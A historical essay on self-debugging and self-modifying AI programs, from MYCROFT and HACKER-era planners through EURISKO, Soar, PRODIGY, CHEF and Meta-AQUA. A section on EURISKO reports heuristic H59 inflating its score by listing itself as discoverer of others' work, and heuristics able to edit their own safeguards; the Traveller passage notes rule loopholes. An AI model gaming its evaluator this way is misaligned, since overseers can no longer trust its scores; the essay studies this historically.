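While the planning researchers tried to avoid bad plans, Ira Goldstein worked on better ways to diagnose them. His program MYCROFT debugged drawings in Logo, a programming language for children in which commands move a cursor called the turtle around the screen. FORWARD 100 moves the turtle 100 units and draws a line, and RIGHT 120 turns it 120 degrees.

Goldstein used the term "model" for MYCROFT's description of the intended picture. Goldstein and Miller use his notation to describe a wishing well. The model lists three parts: a triangular roof, a line for the pole and a square well. It also states how they fit together, for example that the roof is above the pole and that the pole meets the middle of the roof's bottom side. Any statement in the model that is false of the finished drawing is a violation, which signals a failure.

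To find the lines responsible for a violation, MYCROFT has to work out the program's plan, meaning which lines draw which part. It can then edit those lines, using knowledge of how to make each kind of statement true. If a drawing has several violations, the order of repair matters, because moving a part into place achieves little if its shape is wrong. Miller lists the order of repair among the main ideas of Goldstein's work, along with linearity, meaning that MYCROFT, like HACKER, began by treating the parts as independent.

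MYCROFT can catch only faults that the model covers. If nobody had written down that the bottom of the roof should be horizontal, a drawing with a crooked roof could pass.

### Blaming the choice behind the plan

Goldstein and Miller then tried to combine planning and debugging in one theory, with a planner called PATN and a debugger called DAPR. In December 1976, they described PATN as "only a design", not yet implemented but precise enough to simulate by hand on simple problems. By contrast, Sacerdoti's *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975) describes NOAH as "a set of running computer programs".

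PATN represents planning as a path through a network of choices. It first looks for a known solution in its library. If it finds none, it tries to divide the problem into parts, and if that fails, it restates the problem. When it divides a problem, it either treats the parts as independent, which is the linear assumption, or accounts for their interactions. It treats them as independent unless a critic rules this out.

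This default is often right and lets the planner attempt unfamiliar problems, but it sometimes produces what Goldstein and Miller call a rational bug, a mistake that follows from a reasonable rule of thumb. In case of such mistakes, PATN would save a record of its choices with each plan and add a warning, or caveat, wherever it had relied on a rule of thumb.

Their example is a drawing of a face in which the head and both eyes are circles, and the eyes have to be inside the head. PATN would design each part independently and give the circles the same default size, so the eyes would not fit. DAPR would first check which statements in the model are false, then look at the state of the program when the trouble appeared, as HACKER did. If neither was enough, it would turn to the record and find the caveat that PATN had assumed the parts were independent without proving it. It would then look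 more closely at "inside" and find that it constrains the sizes. DAPR would undo that choice and have PATN plan again from there. It could also add a critic, so that PATN took sizes into account whenever one part had to go inside another.

In this theory, a critic is one more condition on a choice in the planner. Goldstein and Miller regard that as their advance over HACKER, whose bug types they thought had no underlying order. They also found HACKER's tower bug in Logo animation. A program that takes a snapshot of a shape for later use has to erase that region of the screen, so it must take the snapshot before it draws anything there that should stay. This partly supports Sussman's hope that types of bug do not depend on the domain.

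DAPR could therefore trace a failure to the linear assumption itself, which HACKER could not do. It still would not have solved the anomaly with PATN as first described, because PATN's alternatives to assuming independence were to add properties to the parts, such as size, or to fix the order of the whole goals. For a tower, the critic would choose "B on C" first, which is the seven-move order. Goldstein and Miller suggest replacing PATN's sequences with nets like NOAH's, which would give DAPR a correct alternative to choose.

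### The faults that NOAH's nets left in place

NOAH made one class of HACKER's repairs unnecessary. HACKER learned that two goals interfered only after a plan had failed, whereas NOAH checked every plan for such interference. Sacerdoti, rather than the program, had learned why planners failed on problems like this one, and he designed a representation that avoided the failure.

Leaving the order open does not help with HACKER's problem of putting A and B side by side on C, because whichever block goes first still lands in the middle. The planner would have to leave the *position* open instead, and a programmer would have to build in that ability. Goldstein and Miller object more broadly that NOAH plans mainly by breaking goals into smaller goals, which helps little when a problem calls for repetition or a different description.

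NOAH's critics also depend on a correct description of each action. Goldstein and Miller's description of the move "put A on B" includes a line saying that B no longer has a clear top. If the designer had forgotten that line, Resolve Conflicts would find nothing wrong with the three-block plan, which would require only that C be moved off A before A is put on B. Three orders of the moves meet that requirement, and one of them builds the tower. If NOAH happened to pick that one, the plan would succeed and the mistake in the description would go unnoticed.

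## Programs that inspected and rewrote their own control rules (1976–1990)

NOAH avoided HACKER's mistake because Sacerdoti changed NOAH's planning method. A program can make such a change itself only if it has access to its own control knowledge, which determines the rule it applies next or the goal it works on first. In most programs of the early 1970s, this knowledge was part of the code that ran the rules, where the program could not examine it. Researchers began to write it down separately, at first so that a program could consult it and later so that a program could change it.

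### Rules about rules

Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS at Stanford in the mid-1970s to help doctors add rules to MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections. MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. To answer a question, it ran every relevant rule, and by 1978 there could be about 50 of them. Davis expected this to become too slow as the number of rules grew, so he introduced meta-rules, which are rules about which other rules to use.

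One of Davis's examples is a meta-rule for patients with a pelvic abscess. It gives moderate support to trying MYCIN's rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, before those that mention gram-positive rods. The program finds these rules by examining their conditions, not by name, so the meta-rule also covers any matching rule that a doctor adds later. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) presents such strategies as a way to control which rules run when the usual selection methods become ineffective.

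TEIRESIAS also had "rule models" (*Meta-Level Knowledge*, 1977), which described the contents of existing rules. If most rules on a topic shared a condition and a doctor's new rule lacked it, TEIRESIAS could point out the omission. The doctor then decided whether to change the rule.

Mark Stefik's MOLGEN, another Stanford program, planned gene-cloning experiments and divided its planning into three layers. The bottom layer contained laboratory steps, the middle layer added and refined those steps, and the top layer decided whether to continue, postpone a decision, guess, or undo a guess. In one experiment, MOLGEN needed an antibiotic to kill bacteria that had not taken up a new gene, so the DNA that carried the gene also had to make its host resistant. MOLGEN postponed the choice of antibiotic until other decisions had narrowed the options. When MOLGEN had postponed every open decision, the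 top layer switched to guessing.

NOAH left the order of steps undecided, while MOLGEN could also leave undecided which objects the steps would use. Stefik wrote MOLGEN's strategy layer, and the program did not revise it.

### Access to the interpreter

A program that can read its own rules may still be unable to inspect or change its interpreter, the program that carries out those rules. Brian Smith, at MIT, removed this limit in 3-Lisp, a programming language he described in his 1982 thesis.

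In ordinary Lisp, a program can build a piece of code and run it, because Lisp code is itself a list that Lisp can manipulate. But the program cannot normally get hold of what the interpreter is doing at that moment. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a reflective procedure, which runs at the interpreter's level and receives three things from the computation that called it:

- the expression that the interpreter was about to evaluate;
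- the environment, which records the current values of the variables;
- the continuation, which represents everything the computation has left to do.

An ordinary planner would stop with an error if it used a variable for a spare block and that variable had no value. A reflective procedure around the expression could detect that the value was missing from the environment, add one, and pass it to the continuation. The planner would then resume where it needed the block.

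The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so it needs another interpreter to run it, and so on without end. A real computer can still run 3-Lisp because it can wait to create each interpreter until a procedure uses it.

In 1987 Pattie Maes, in Brussels, specified that to be useful in this way, a self-description must be causally connected to the system it describes, so that a change in either one produces the corresponding change in the other. Her example was a program that controls a robot arm and stores a record of the arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the record should change, and if the program edits the record, the arm should move. A log file would not qualify, because editing the log does not alter what happened. Koch credits Maes with clarifying the causal condition that he applies to reflexive change.

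HACKER's comments partly met this requirement because they shaped its repairs, but changing the comment about PUTON would not have changed PUTON's prerequisites. In 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure edits the same environment that the computation then uses, so the description and the process cannot diverge.

3-Lisp lets a program change itself but doesn't help it decide what to change. A programmer could write a debugger like HACKER's in 3-Lisp and let it alter its own interpreter, but the debugger would still need knowledge about bugs in interpreters.

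### Heuristics that work on heuristics

Douglas Lenat tried to supply that knowledge as heuristics, or rules of thumb. His first program of this kind was AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, such as looking for extreme examples of a concept. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes by modifying and combining concepts.

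The journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10% after about 200 discoveries. One late invention was the set of numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat attributed the decline to AM's heuristics, which suited sets but not the number theory it had moved on to, and to its inability to write new ones.

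EURISKO, a program Lenat began in 1976, could modify its own heuristics. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stores every concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a game has slots for its range and for its Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic is also a unit. Its slots include a quick test of whether it might be relevant, a slower test of whether it is, the actions it takes, and its own Worth. Since heuristics and weapons have the same format, a heuristic that modifies concepts can also modify other heuristics.

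EURISKO did not need Davis's separation between rules and meta-rules. Lenat had argued against that separation and was amused when EURISKO created a category of meta-rules anyway. The program kept the category because it had found that running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts.

Lenat follows one heuristic, H12, through a full cycle of repair:

1. H12 had been successful many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record.
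2. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND. EURISKO made a copy in which OR replaced AND, so that the copy would pass the test more often.
3. The copy did pass more often, but it never turned out to be truly relevant more often than the original. EURISKO classed the change as a mistake and deleted the copy.
4. EURISKO then wrote new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another ruled out generalising the quick test at all, and a third ruled out changing the main connective in any slot.
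5. Because most of these were probably too broad, EURISKO gave each only some chance of taking effect and recorded how it performed. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, along with a variant of the ban on generalising the quick test.

Unlike HACKER, EURISKO had changed how it would generalise next time, which makes this a repair to the method that produces repairs.

### When editing code makes it worse

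EURISKO took six years to get that far because Lenat's first attempts produced heuristics that were useless or harmful. In the early versions, a heuristic had two working slots, IF and THEN, each holding a large block of Lisp code. A random change to a large block of code almost always breaks it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of specialised slots. For example, many heuristics printed something at the end, so he created a slot for final printing and removed those commands from THEN. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes to heuristics began to produce usable ones.

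This experience also changed Lenat's view of AM, which had worked by editing short Lisp definitions. For example, AM defined a set of sets as a set whose every element is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a list whose every element is a list, which is also a sensible concept. Lenat concluded that such edits so often produced sensible concepts because Lisp expresses elementary mathematics very compactly. Once AM's definitions had grown to half a page, the same kind of edit mostly produced nonsense. Lenat and John Seely Brown returned to the problem in their 1984 paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

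EURISKO also had access to its control code. It represented its main loop, in which it selected a task, carried it out and reviewed the results, as units. This helped it explain what it was doing and detect possible infinite loops. Lenat had wanted the program to improve this code, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". He blamed EURISKO's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

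Lisp has two tests of equality, EQ and EQUAL. EQ is faster but returns "false" for some structures that EQUAL treats as the same. In a smaller experiment, EURISKO detected the relationship between them and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own code. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, though a few made the program faster.

EURISKO could usefully edit code when each piece was short and had a known purpose, expected format and typical running time. Giving it access to a large block of code without that information mostly added ways for it to break its own code.

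### The fleet-design contests

EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game called Traveller. Each contestant designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat, who had never played the game, added 146 concepts from the rules to EURISKO by hand and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner, and tested them on recorded battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and violated the others. Assigning blame by experiment in this way suits a simulator, because losing a battle there wastes only time.

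EURISKO could still misdiagnose a failure. Energy guns did badly because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them, and their Worth fell from 500 to 100. EURISKO inferred that a weapon that cannot hit at long range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considers this a good rule, although range was not the main problem with energy guns. A mistaken diagnosis can therefore still lead to a change that improves later plans.

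After about 10,000 simulated battles, by Johnson's count, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. One was a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit. The idea for it came from a lifeboat that kept surviving when the rest of its fleet was defeated. The fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet, fast and unarmoured, won in 1982. According to Lenat, many of EURISKO's specific designs had become illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics still applied. One of these was to choose a nearly extreme value, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100.

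The second win is better evidence of useful learning than the first, because heuristics learned under one set of rules also worked under another. Neither win shows much about naval warfare. Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

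The wins also don't show what EURISKO could do alone. After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, on the forum LessWrong, suspects that even 40% is too generous to the program because Lenat had it to promote, but this is speculation about his motives. Lenat's own account gives a more concrete reason for doubt. It mentions that a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so somebody else had evidently found much of the same strategy.

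A useful experiment would have compared EURISKO with a program that made random changes and whose results Lenat reviewed in the same way. Lenat reports that heuristics greatly outperformed random mutation in a simulation of evolving animals, but he gives no figures and offers no such comparison for the fleets. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar complaint about AM, calling it a "methodological failure" because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Ken Haase, who was rebuilding EURISKO at MIT under the name Cyrano, was kinder to Lenat in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987). He considered Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems unusual in a field that tended to move on after a few examples.

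Independent checks were hard because Lenat did not release EURISKO's code, and he later said that he had kept no copy. After his death in 2023, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame found previously password-protected files for AM, EURISKO and Traveller in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that another user has since run EURISKO in Medley, a revived Lisp system, "with almost no changes". According to a forum post, *Eurisko lives*, the people working on it promised to release the Traveller material later. Repeating the contest would be harder than running the program, because Lenat's later work at Xerox may be lost and the archive cannot supply the judgements he made each morning.

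### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so highly. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59 gained Worth from other heuristics' work.

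H59 got a high score by changing the records that EURISKO used to judge heuristics, without changing the criterion itself. EURISKO could not detect the problem because H59 was an excellent heuristic by EURISKO's own measure. Lenat noticed only because he looked at what H59 did as well as its score.

Lenat found this type of cheating difficult to prevent. Heuristics could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He retreated from this original design by setting aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. The protected code gave EURISKO a fixed standard for judging its changes, which Koch argues any guarantee about self-modification requires. Programmers face the same problem with recent agents that exploit their evaluators.

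EURISKO nearly lost all its machine-written heuristics when one experiment produced a heuristic for deleting them. That heuristic was itself machine-written, and by luck it was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

### Soar and the impasse

Soar lets a program change much less of itself. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed it at Carnegie Mellon University from the early 1980s as a general architecture for problem solving. In its original form, Soar learns only by adding rules. It cannot edit its existing rules or its decision procedure.

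Soar works in repeated cycles. All the rules that match the current situation fire at once. Some propose operators, which are possible actions such as moving a block, and others add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. If the procedure cannot select one, or Soar cannot make progress with the one selected, Soar has reached an impasse.

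| Impasse | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Tie | Several operators are acceptable and no preference separates them |
| Conflict | The preferences contradict each other, as when X is better than Y and Y is better than X |
| No change | No rule proposes an operator, or no rule can carry out the selected one |
| Rejection | Other preferences have ruled out every candidate |

Soar responds to any impasse by creating a subgoal to find the missing knowledge. It works on the subgoal the same way it works on the original problem, so it can reach another impasse and create a further subgoal.

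In the Sussman anomaly, for example, block C starts on block A and the goal is a tower of A on B on C. Suppose Soar has rules for legal moves but none for choosing between them.

1. Three moves are legal: C to the table, C onto B, and B onto C. Soar cannot choose, so there is a tie.
2. In a subgoal, Soar tries "C to the table" on an internal copy of the situation. All the blocks are now on the table and six moves are legal, which produces a second tie and a second subgoal.
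3. In the second subgoal, Soar tries "B onto C". There are now three legal moves and a third tie.
4. In the third subgoal, Soar tries "A onto B", which completes the tower. It therefore marks this move as best, and the third tie is resolved.
5. Since "B onto C" led to success, Soar marks it as best and resolves the second tie. It then does the same for "C to the table", which resolves the first.

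This version assumes that Soar happens to try the right move first each time. Otherwise, it would explore some wrong moves before reaching the same result.

Unlike HACKER, Soar chooses between individual moves, so it can interrupt work on one goal to achieve the other. But it found the solution by search and has no explanation of why the goals interfere.

### Storing the result as a chunk

Each time Soar resolves an impasse, it turns the result into a new rule, or chunk, through a process called chunking. Soar keeps a record of which rules fired in the subgoal and which facts they used. It traces back from the result through this record to facts that were present before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of the chunk, and the result becomes its action.

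For the first tie, the chunk would look roughly like this in plain words:

```
If   the goal is X on Y, and Y on Z
     Z is on X
     Y and Z have clear tops
     "move Z to the table" is a possible move
then "move Z to the table" is the best move
```

When this arrangement recurs, even with different blocks, the chunk fires before the decision and no impasse occurs. Soar also learns chunks from the second and third ties, so it can make all three moves without a search. The chunk does not include any block colours, because no step in the search depended on them.

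The chunk does not apply if a fourth block sits on C, because C no longer has a clear top. Soar then has to search again and learn another chunk, whereas HACKER's clearing procedure could handle a tower of any height.

Chunking avoids the mistake in Miller's triangle example because Soar replaces its internal labels for objects with variables but keeps constants such as numbers. A chunk can still be too general if the search relied on something the record did not include.

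An impasse is also a limited failure signal, because it occurs when Soar lacks the knowledge to decide, not when a decision is wrong. Suppose a faulty rule marks "B onto C" as the best first move in the anomaly. Soar has a clear preference, so it makes the move and never creates the subgoal in which it might have found a better one. Laird addressed this in 1988 with a method for recovering from incorrect knowledge. Once Soar learns that a decision was wrong, it deliberately reconsiders it and learns new chunks that override the faulty rule. The faulty rule stays in memory, in keeping with Soar's policy of only adding rules, so every correction makes the collection larger.

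### Rules that cost more than they save

A program has to check whether a learned rule applies before using it. This check takes time even when the rule does not apply, so a program can become slower even if every rule it learns is correct. Researchers call this the utility problem.

Steven Minton, at Carnegie Mellon, had found by 1985 that a problem solver could become slower if it stored every useful sequence of moves. He then studied control rules in a planner called PRODIGY. When a choice succeeded or failed, PRODIGY used its description of the domain to explain why, and turned the explanation into a rule for similar choices. This technique is known as explanation-based learning. Minton measured the value of a rule as

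$$\text{utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency}) - \text{average match cost},$$

where the match cost is the time it takes to check the rule's conditions, and the application frequency is the fraction of checks in which the rule applies.

If a rule saves 2 seconds of search when it applies, but applies in only 1 of every 100 checks, it saves an average of 0.02 seconds per check. If each check takes 0.03 seconds, the planner loses 0.01 seconds per check and would be better off without the rule, even if its advice is right every time it applies. Miller had made much the same argument about critics for rare bugs, and Minton's formula made the trade-off measurable.

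PRODIGY used the formula to decide which rules to keep. It first simplified a new rule's conditions so that they were faster to check. While solving further problems, it measured how long the rule took to match and how often it applied, and it discarded rules that took more time to match than they saved. Measuring the time saved would have required solving each problem again without the rule, so PRODIGY estimated it from the example that had produced the rule.

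Minton tested the system on 100 problems in each of three domains: the blocks world, a robot that moves boxes between rooms, and machine-shop scheduling. With this selection, the learned rules made PRODIGY faster in all three. A program can therefore benefit from learning control rules despite the utility problem, but it has to evaluate how much time they take to use as well as whether they are correct. Formal research on the value of deliberation addresses the related question of when further thinking is worth the time it takes.

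Oren Etzioni then questioned whether PRODIGY needed to learn from examples. His program STATIC analysed the description of a domain and wrote control rules without solving any training problems. In 1991, he reported that STATIC produced its rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY's learning method in Minton's three domains, and that its rules sped up the planner by up to three times as much as the learned ones. In these domains, the descriptions written by PRODIGY's programmers already implied much of what it had learned from experience.

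Soar had a similar problem. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that some of its chunks could reduce the number of steps in a task yet greatly increase the total running time. They called these "expensive chunks".

A route across a grid illustrates the cause. Suppose Soar learns a chunk that applies if a square is linked to the destination by six steps between neighbouring squares. Each square can have four neighbours, so Soar may have to check $4^6 = 4{,}096$ partial routes to find out whether this one rule applies. Matching the rule's conditions then requires the search that the rule was supposed to avoid. For a route of twelve steps, Soar may have to check $4^{12}$ partial routes, or nearly 17 million.

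Tambe and his colleagues restricted how Soar could describe a situation, so that each attribute of an object had only one value. For example, separate attributes for the squares to the north, south, east and west would replace a single "neighbours" attribute that had four values. Each condition then has at most one match, so the time needed to check a chunk rises only in proportion to its length. However, each chunk covers fewer cases. One chunk about neighbours can describe every six-step route, while the restricted version needs a separate chunk for each sequence of directions.

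## From repairing the plan to repairing the planner (1986–2008)

Soar and PRODIGY learned mainly to reach decisions with less search. CHEF, which Kristian Hammond wrote at Yale in the mid-1980s, learned from dishes that went wrong. It created Szechwan recipes by case-based planning, finding an old recipe close to the request and altering it.

Suppose a user asks for a stir-fry of beef with crisp broccoli, and CHEF has a recipe for beef with green beans.

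1. CHEF replaces the beans with broccoli and runs the new recipe in a simulator, which has rules for what each cooking step does to the food.
2. The broccoli comes out soggy. CHEF expected it to be crisp, and this broken expectation is the failure signal.
3. CHEF traces the result back through the simulator's rules. Frying the beef released liquid, and the broccoli lost its crispness by cooking in it.
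4. This explanation fits a stored type of failure, in which a side effect of one step spoils a condition that a simultaneous step depends on. The type has several general remedies attached, such as getting rid of the side effect or separating the two steps.
5. CHEF separates the steps. The new recipe fries the broccoli, takes it out, fries the beef, and puts the broccoli back.
6. CHEF stores the repaired recipe, along with a warning that frying meat and a crisp vegetable together makes the vegetable soggy.

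If somebody then asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF applies the warning before choosing a recipe to start from. It looks for one that avoids the problem, finds the repaired broccoli recipe, and changes the ingredients.

*Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* (Hammond, 1987) uses the causal explanation of a failure to select an abstract repair strategy, which determines the specific changes to the plan. The strategy of separating two steps is not specific to food, so it could apply to other kinds of plan. *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* (Hammond, 1986) contrasts CHEF's "anticipate and avoid" approach with the "create and debug" approach of earlier planners. HACKER's critics could also catch a known bug before a plan ran, but they needed a draft plan to inspect.

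CHEF's warnings changed how it chose recipes, but it always diagnosed failures as faults in the recipe. The broccoli turned soggy because CHEF swapped one vegetable for another without checking whether they cook alike, and it kept making substitutions that way.

### Debugging the planner

*Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* (Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, 1991) asked of all such programs, "What exactly is being debugged?" Researchers had usually assumed it was the plan. That made sense while a plan was a complete program and a simple interpreter carried it out, because any mistake had to be in the plan.

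Collins and his colleagues at Northwestern University used chess to show where this fails. A plan to keep a piece safe might tell the player to watch for threats and respond to each one by moving the piece, guarding it or blocking the attack. A player that ran only this plan would do nothing but watch until the game ended. A sensible design gives the watching to a shared component, which alerts the relevant plan when a threat appears. If that component misses a threat, every plan that relies on it can fail, even though the plans themselves are sound.

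The shared component is also a good place to make repairs, since a better threat detector improves every plan that uses it. Collins and colleagues advised, "when a plan fails, debug the planner, not just the plan." They compared this to a factory that turns out a faulty item. The factory can fix the item, but it makes more sense to find the stage of production that introduced the fault.

To follow this advice, a planner needs a description of its own parts. The Northwestern group borrowed model-based diagnosis from electronics. An engineer uses a model of a circuit to predict the voltage at each point if every component works, measures the real voltages, and looks for a component whose failure would explain the difference. The group's planner similarly uses a model of itself to predict how its plans will turn out.

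Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues (1990) argue that planners depend on such self-knowledge anyway. Chemists sometimes put a stopper in a test tube before heating it, so that they know to take it off the heat when the stopper pops. The plan works only if the chemist notices the pop and remembers what it was for. A robot that used this trick would need to know which events attract its attention and how it responds to them.

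### The missed bishop

The group's chess program uses two kinds of rule to detect threats. Threat rules describe what an attack looks like. Focus rules determine where on the board to apply the threat rules, so the program can look for new threats after each move without re-examining the whole position. At first, the program looks only for threats from the piece that has just moved.

This leaves it open to a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. Collins and colleagues trace one case:

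1. The opponent advances a pawn one square, which opens a line from the opponent's bishop to the program's rook.
2. The program looks for threats from the pawn and misses the bishop.
3. It captures the pawn with a knight. It chose this move on the prediction that taking the pawn was worth more than blocking any existing threat.
4. The bishop takes the rook, so the prediction was wrong.
5. The program looks up its justification for the prediction, which it saved when it made the move. It had assumed that there was no serious threat because it had detected none and could detect every threat. That second assumption depended on two others: it had a threat rule for every kind of attack, and its focus rules applied those rules in the right places.
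6. Either assumption could be false, so the program runs an experiment. It applies all its threat rules to the whole board, ignoring the focus rules. This time it detects the bishop's attack, so the threat rules are sound and the focus rules are at fault.
7. The program uses explanation-based learning, the technique PRODIGY used, to write a new focus rule that covers lines opened by another piece's move.

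If the experiment had failed to detect the bishop, the program would have attributed the loss to its threat rules and learned a new one. Losing the same rook could therefore have led to either repair, depending on which part of the planner had failed.

Collins and colleagues report that the repaired program was no longer caught by discovered attacks, whichever pieces were involved and wherever they stood. They give no count of games or positions, so this demonstrates the method but does not measure how well it worked.

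### Tracing the fork

The justifications have a logical structure that guides the search for a fault. Suppose an expectation $E$ rests on three assumptions that must all be true. If $E$ fails, at least one of them must be false:

$$(A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3) \rightarrow E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \neg E \rightarrow (\neg A_1 \lor \neg A_2 \lor \neg A_3).$$

The program can rule out any assumption that it observed to be true while the plan was running. If any one of the three would have been enough for $E$, all three must be false, but the program does not have to explain every failure because repairing one restores the expectation.

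Birnbaum and colleagues apply this to the fork, a chess tactic in which one piece attacks two others at once. A black pawn attacks White's rook and knight. White can save only one, so it saves the rook, which is more valuable, and loses the knight. The program had expected to block every threat.

The program could save the knight only at a moment when the rescue was on its list of pending plans, the capture had not yet happened, and no other plan had higher priority. It sorted the possible moments by which condition was missing. Before Black's pawn move, the rescue was not yet on the list; on White's turn, saving the rook had priority; and after the capture, it was too late to save the knight.

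Each missing condition suggests a remedy. The program could save the knight first, but that would lose the rook. It could delay the capture, for example by putting Black's king in check, but no such move is available. The remaining option is to start the rescue earlier, which, according to the program's model, requires forming the goal earlier and therefore detecting the threat earlier. The program originally looked for threats only one move ahead, so its diagnosis identifies a weakness in that policy.

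Birnbaum and colleagues' achievement was a program that could work out for itself that it should look out for forks sooner. Any chess teacher could have given it that advice, but the program derived it from general statements about how it detected threats and scheduled plans. *Issues in the Justification-Based Diagnosis of Planning Failures* (Birnbaum, Collins and Krulwich, 1989) had described the surrounding machinery for recording justifications, explaining failures and patching rules the year before.

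### Meta-AQUA and the barking dog

Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram developed Meta-AQUA at the Georgia Institute of Technology to study how a program that has diagnosed a failure chooses among several ways to learn. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) gives the fullest account. Meta-AQUA reads simple stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do, so its failures are mistakes of understanding. It uses a planner to organise its learning.

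Cox and Ram define a failure as a mismatch between what the program expected and what happened, including cases where either the expectation or the outcome is missing.

| Failure | What the program expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | One outcome | A different outcome |
| Unexpected success | That its reasoning would fail | The reasoning succeeded |
| Impasse | Nothing, because it tried to find an answer and could not | The answer came from outside |
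| Surprise | Nothing, because it did not try | An event it should have tried to predict |
| False expectation | An event | No event |

Unlike Soar's impasses, these signals include confident mistakes, provided that something later contradicts them.

In one story, a police dog barks at a vase in the house of a character called Elvis. Meta-AQUA has a rule that dogs bark only at living things, so the barking is an anomaly. Its only explanation for barking is that the dog feels threatened, so the program hypothesizes that the vase threatened the dog. The police find marijuana in the vase and arrest Elvis. The story then gives the actual reason, which is that the dog detected the drug.

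Meta-AQUA keeps a trace of its reasoning, including why it raised each question and how it reached each answer. It compares this trace with a library of failure patterns. The matching pattern describes a situation so new that the program had no suitable explanation and retrieved an unsuitable one. It also supplies learning goals. Meta-AQUA must reconcile its definition of barking with the vase and distinguish between the two explanations so that it retrieves the one that applies.

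It then has four things to do:

1. Broaden the definition of barking, so that a dog can bark at any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers.
3. File the new explanation in memory.
4. Refile both explanations, so that barking at a living thing suggests a threat and barking at a container suggests contraband.

The order matters because the last three steps use the definition of barking, and the first one changes it. If the program filed its explanations first, it would file them under a definition it was about to change. Cox and Ram compare this to building a tower of blocks, where the order of the moves also matters. They use a version of Tate's planner NONLIN to order the steps. Its descriptions of the learning methods include a condition called "clear to change", which works like a clear top in the blocks world.

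The repair works in a similar story in which the dog barks at a refrigerator. Meta-AQUA now predicts, before the story mentions any contraband, that the police will find some. The program fails again when the dog barks at a rug, which is neither a living thing nor a container, so it retrieves neither explanation. The story then gives the reason for the barking. Meta-AQUA starts to learn it as a new explanation, but while storing it finds a nearly identical one already in memory. It merges the two and files the result under hiding places, because the first repair had stored correct knowledge where the program could not always find it.

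### Whether the order of learning mattered

To test Meta-AQUA, Cox and Ram used a story generator called Tale-Spin to produce six series of stories, totaling 166 stories and 4,884 sentences. Meta-AQUA read each series once under each of three conditions, starting with the same knowledge each time. In the first, it learned as described above. In the second, it diagnosed failures in the same way but applied the learning methods in random order, without setting goals. In the third, it learned nothing. It earned one point for asking a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct.

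| | Planned learning | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points per series | 93.67 | 76.00 | 46.67 |
| Points, fourth series | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Correct answers, fourth series | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts to learn, fourth series | 8 | 26 | 0 |

Planned learning scored highest in all six series. If planned and random order were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. Its lead ranged from 85 points against 81 in the first series to 103 against 66 in the last. Cox and Ram discuss the fourth series in detail because it had the most interactions between learning methods, so it shows planned learning at its most useful.

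They also conclude that learning in an arbitrary order can be worse than not learning. In the fourth series, this happened in one story, the fourteenth, where random order scored 6 points and no learning scored 7. Over every complete series, random order scored well above no learning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order matters, but little evidence that a bad order does lasting harm.

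Both learning conditions used the same self-diagnosis, so the comparison does not test whether diagnosis was worthwhile. Cox and Ram left a version without diagnosis for future research. Random order is also a weak baseline. A programmer who knew that definitions must change before filing could have written that order into the program, and it might have done as well as a planner that works out the order after every failure.

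Meta-AQUA revised its knowledge and how that knowledge was indexed. Its list of possible causes of failure also included poorly chosen goals and faulty reasoning methods, but the working program could diagnose only faults in its knowledge.

### Modelling the program as a device

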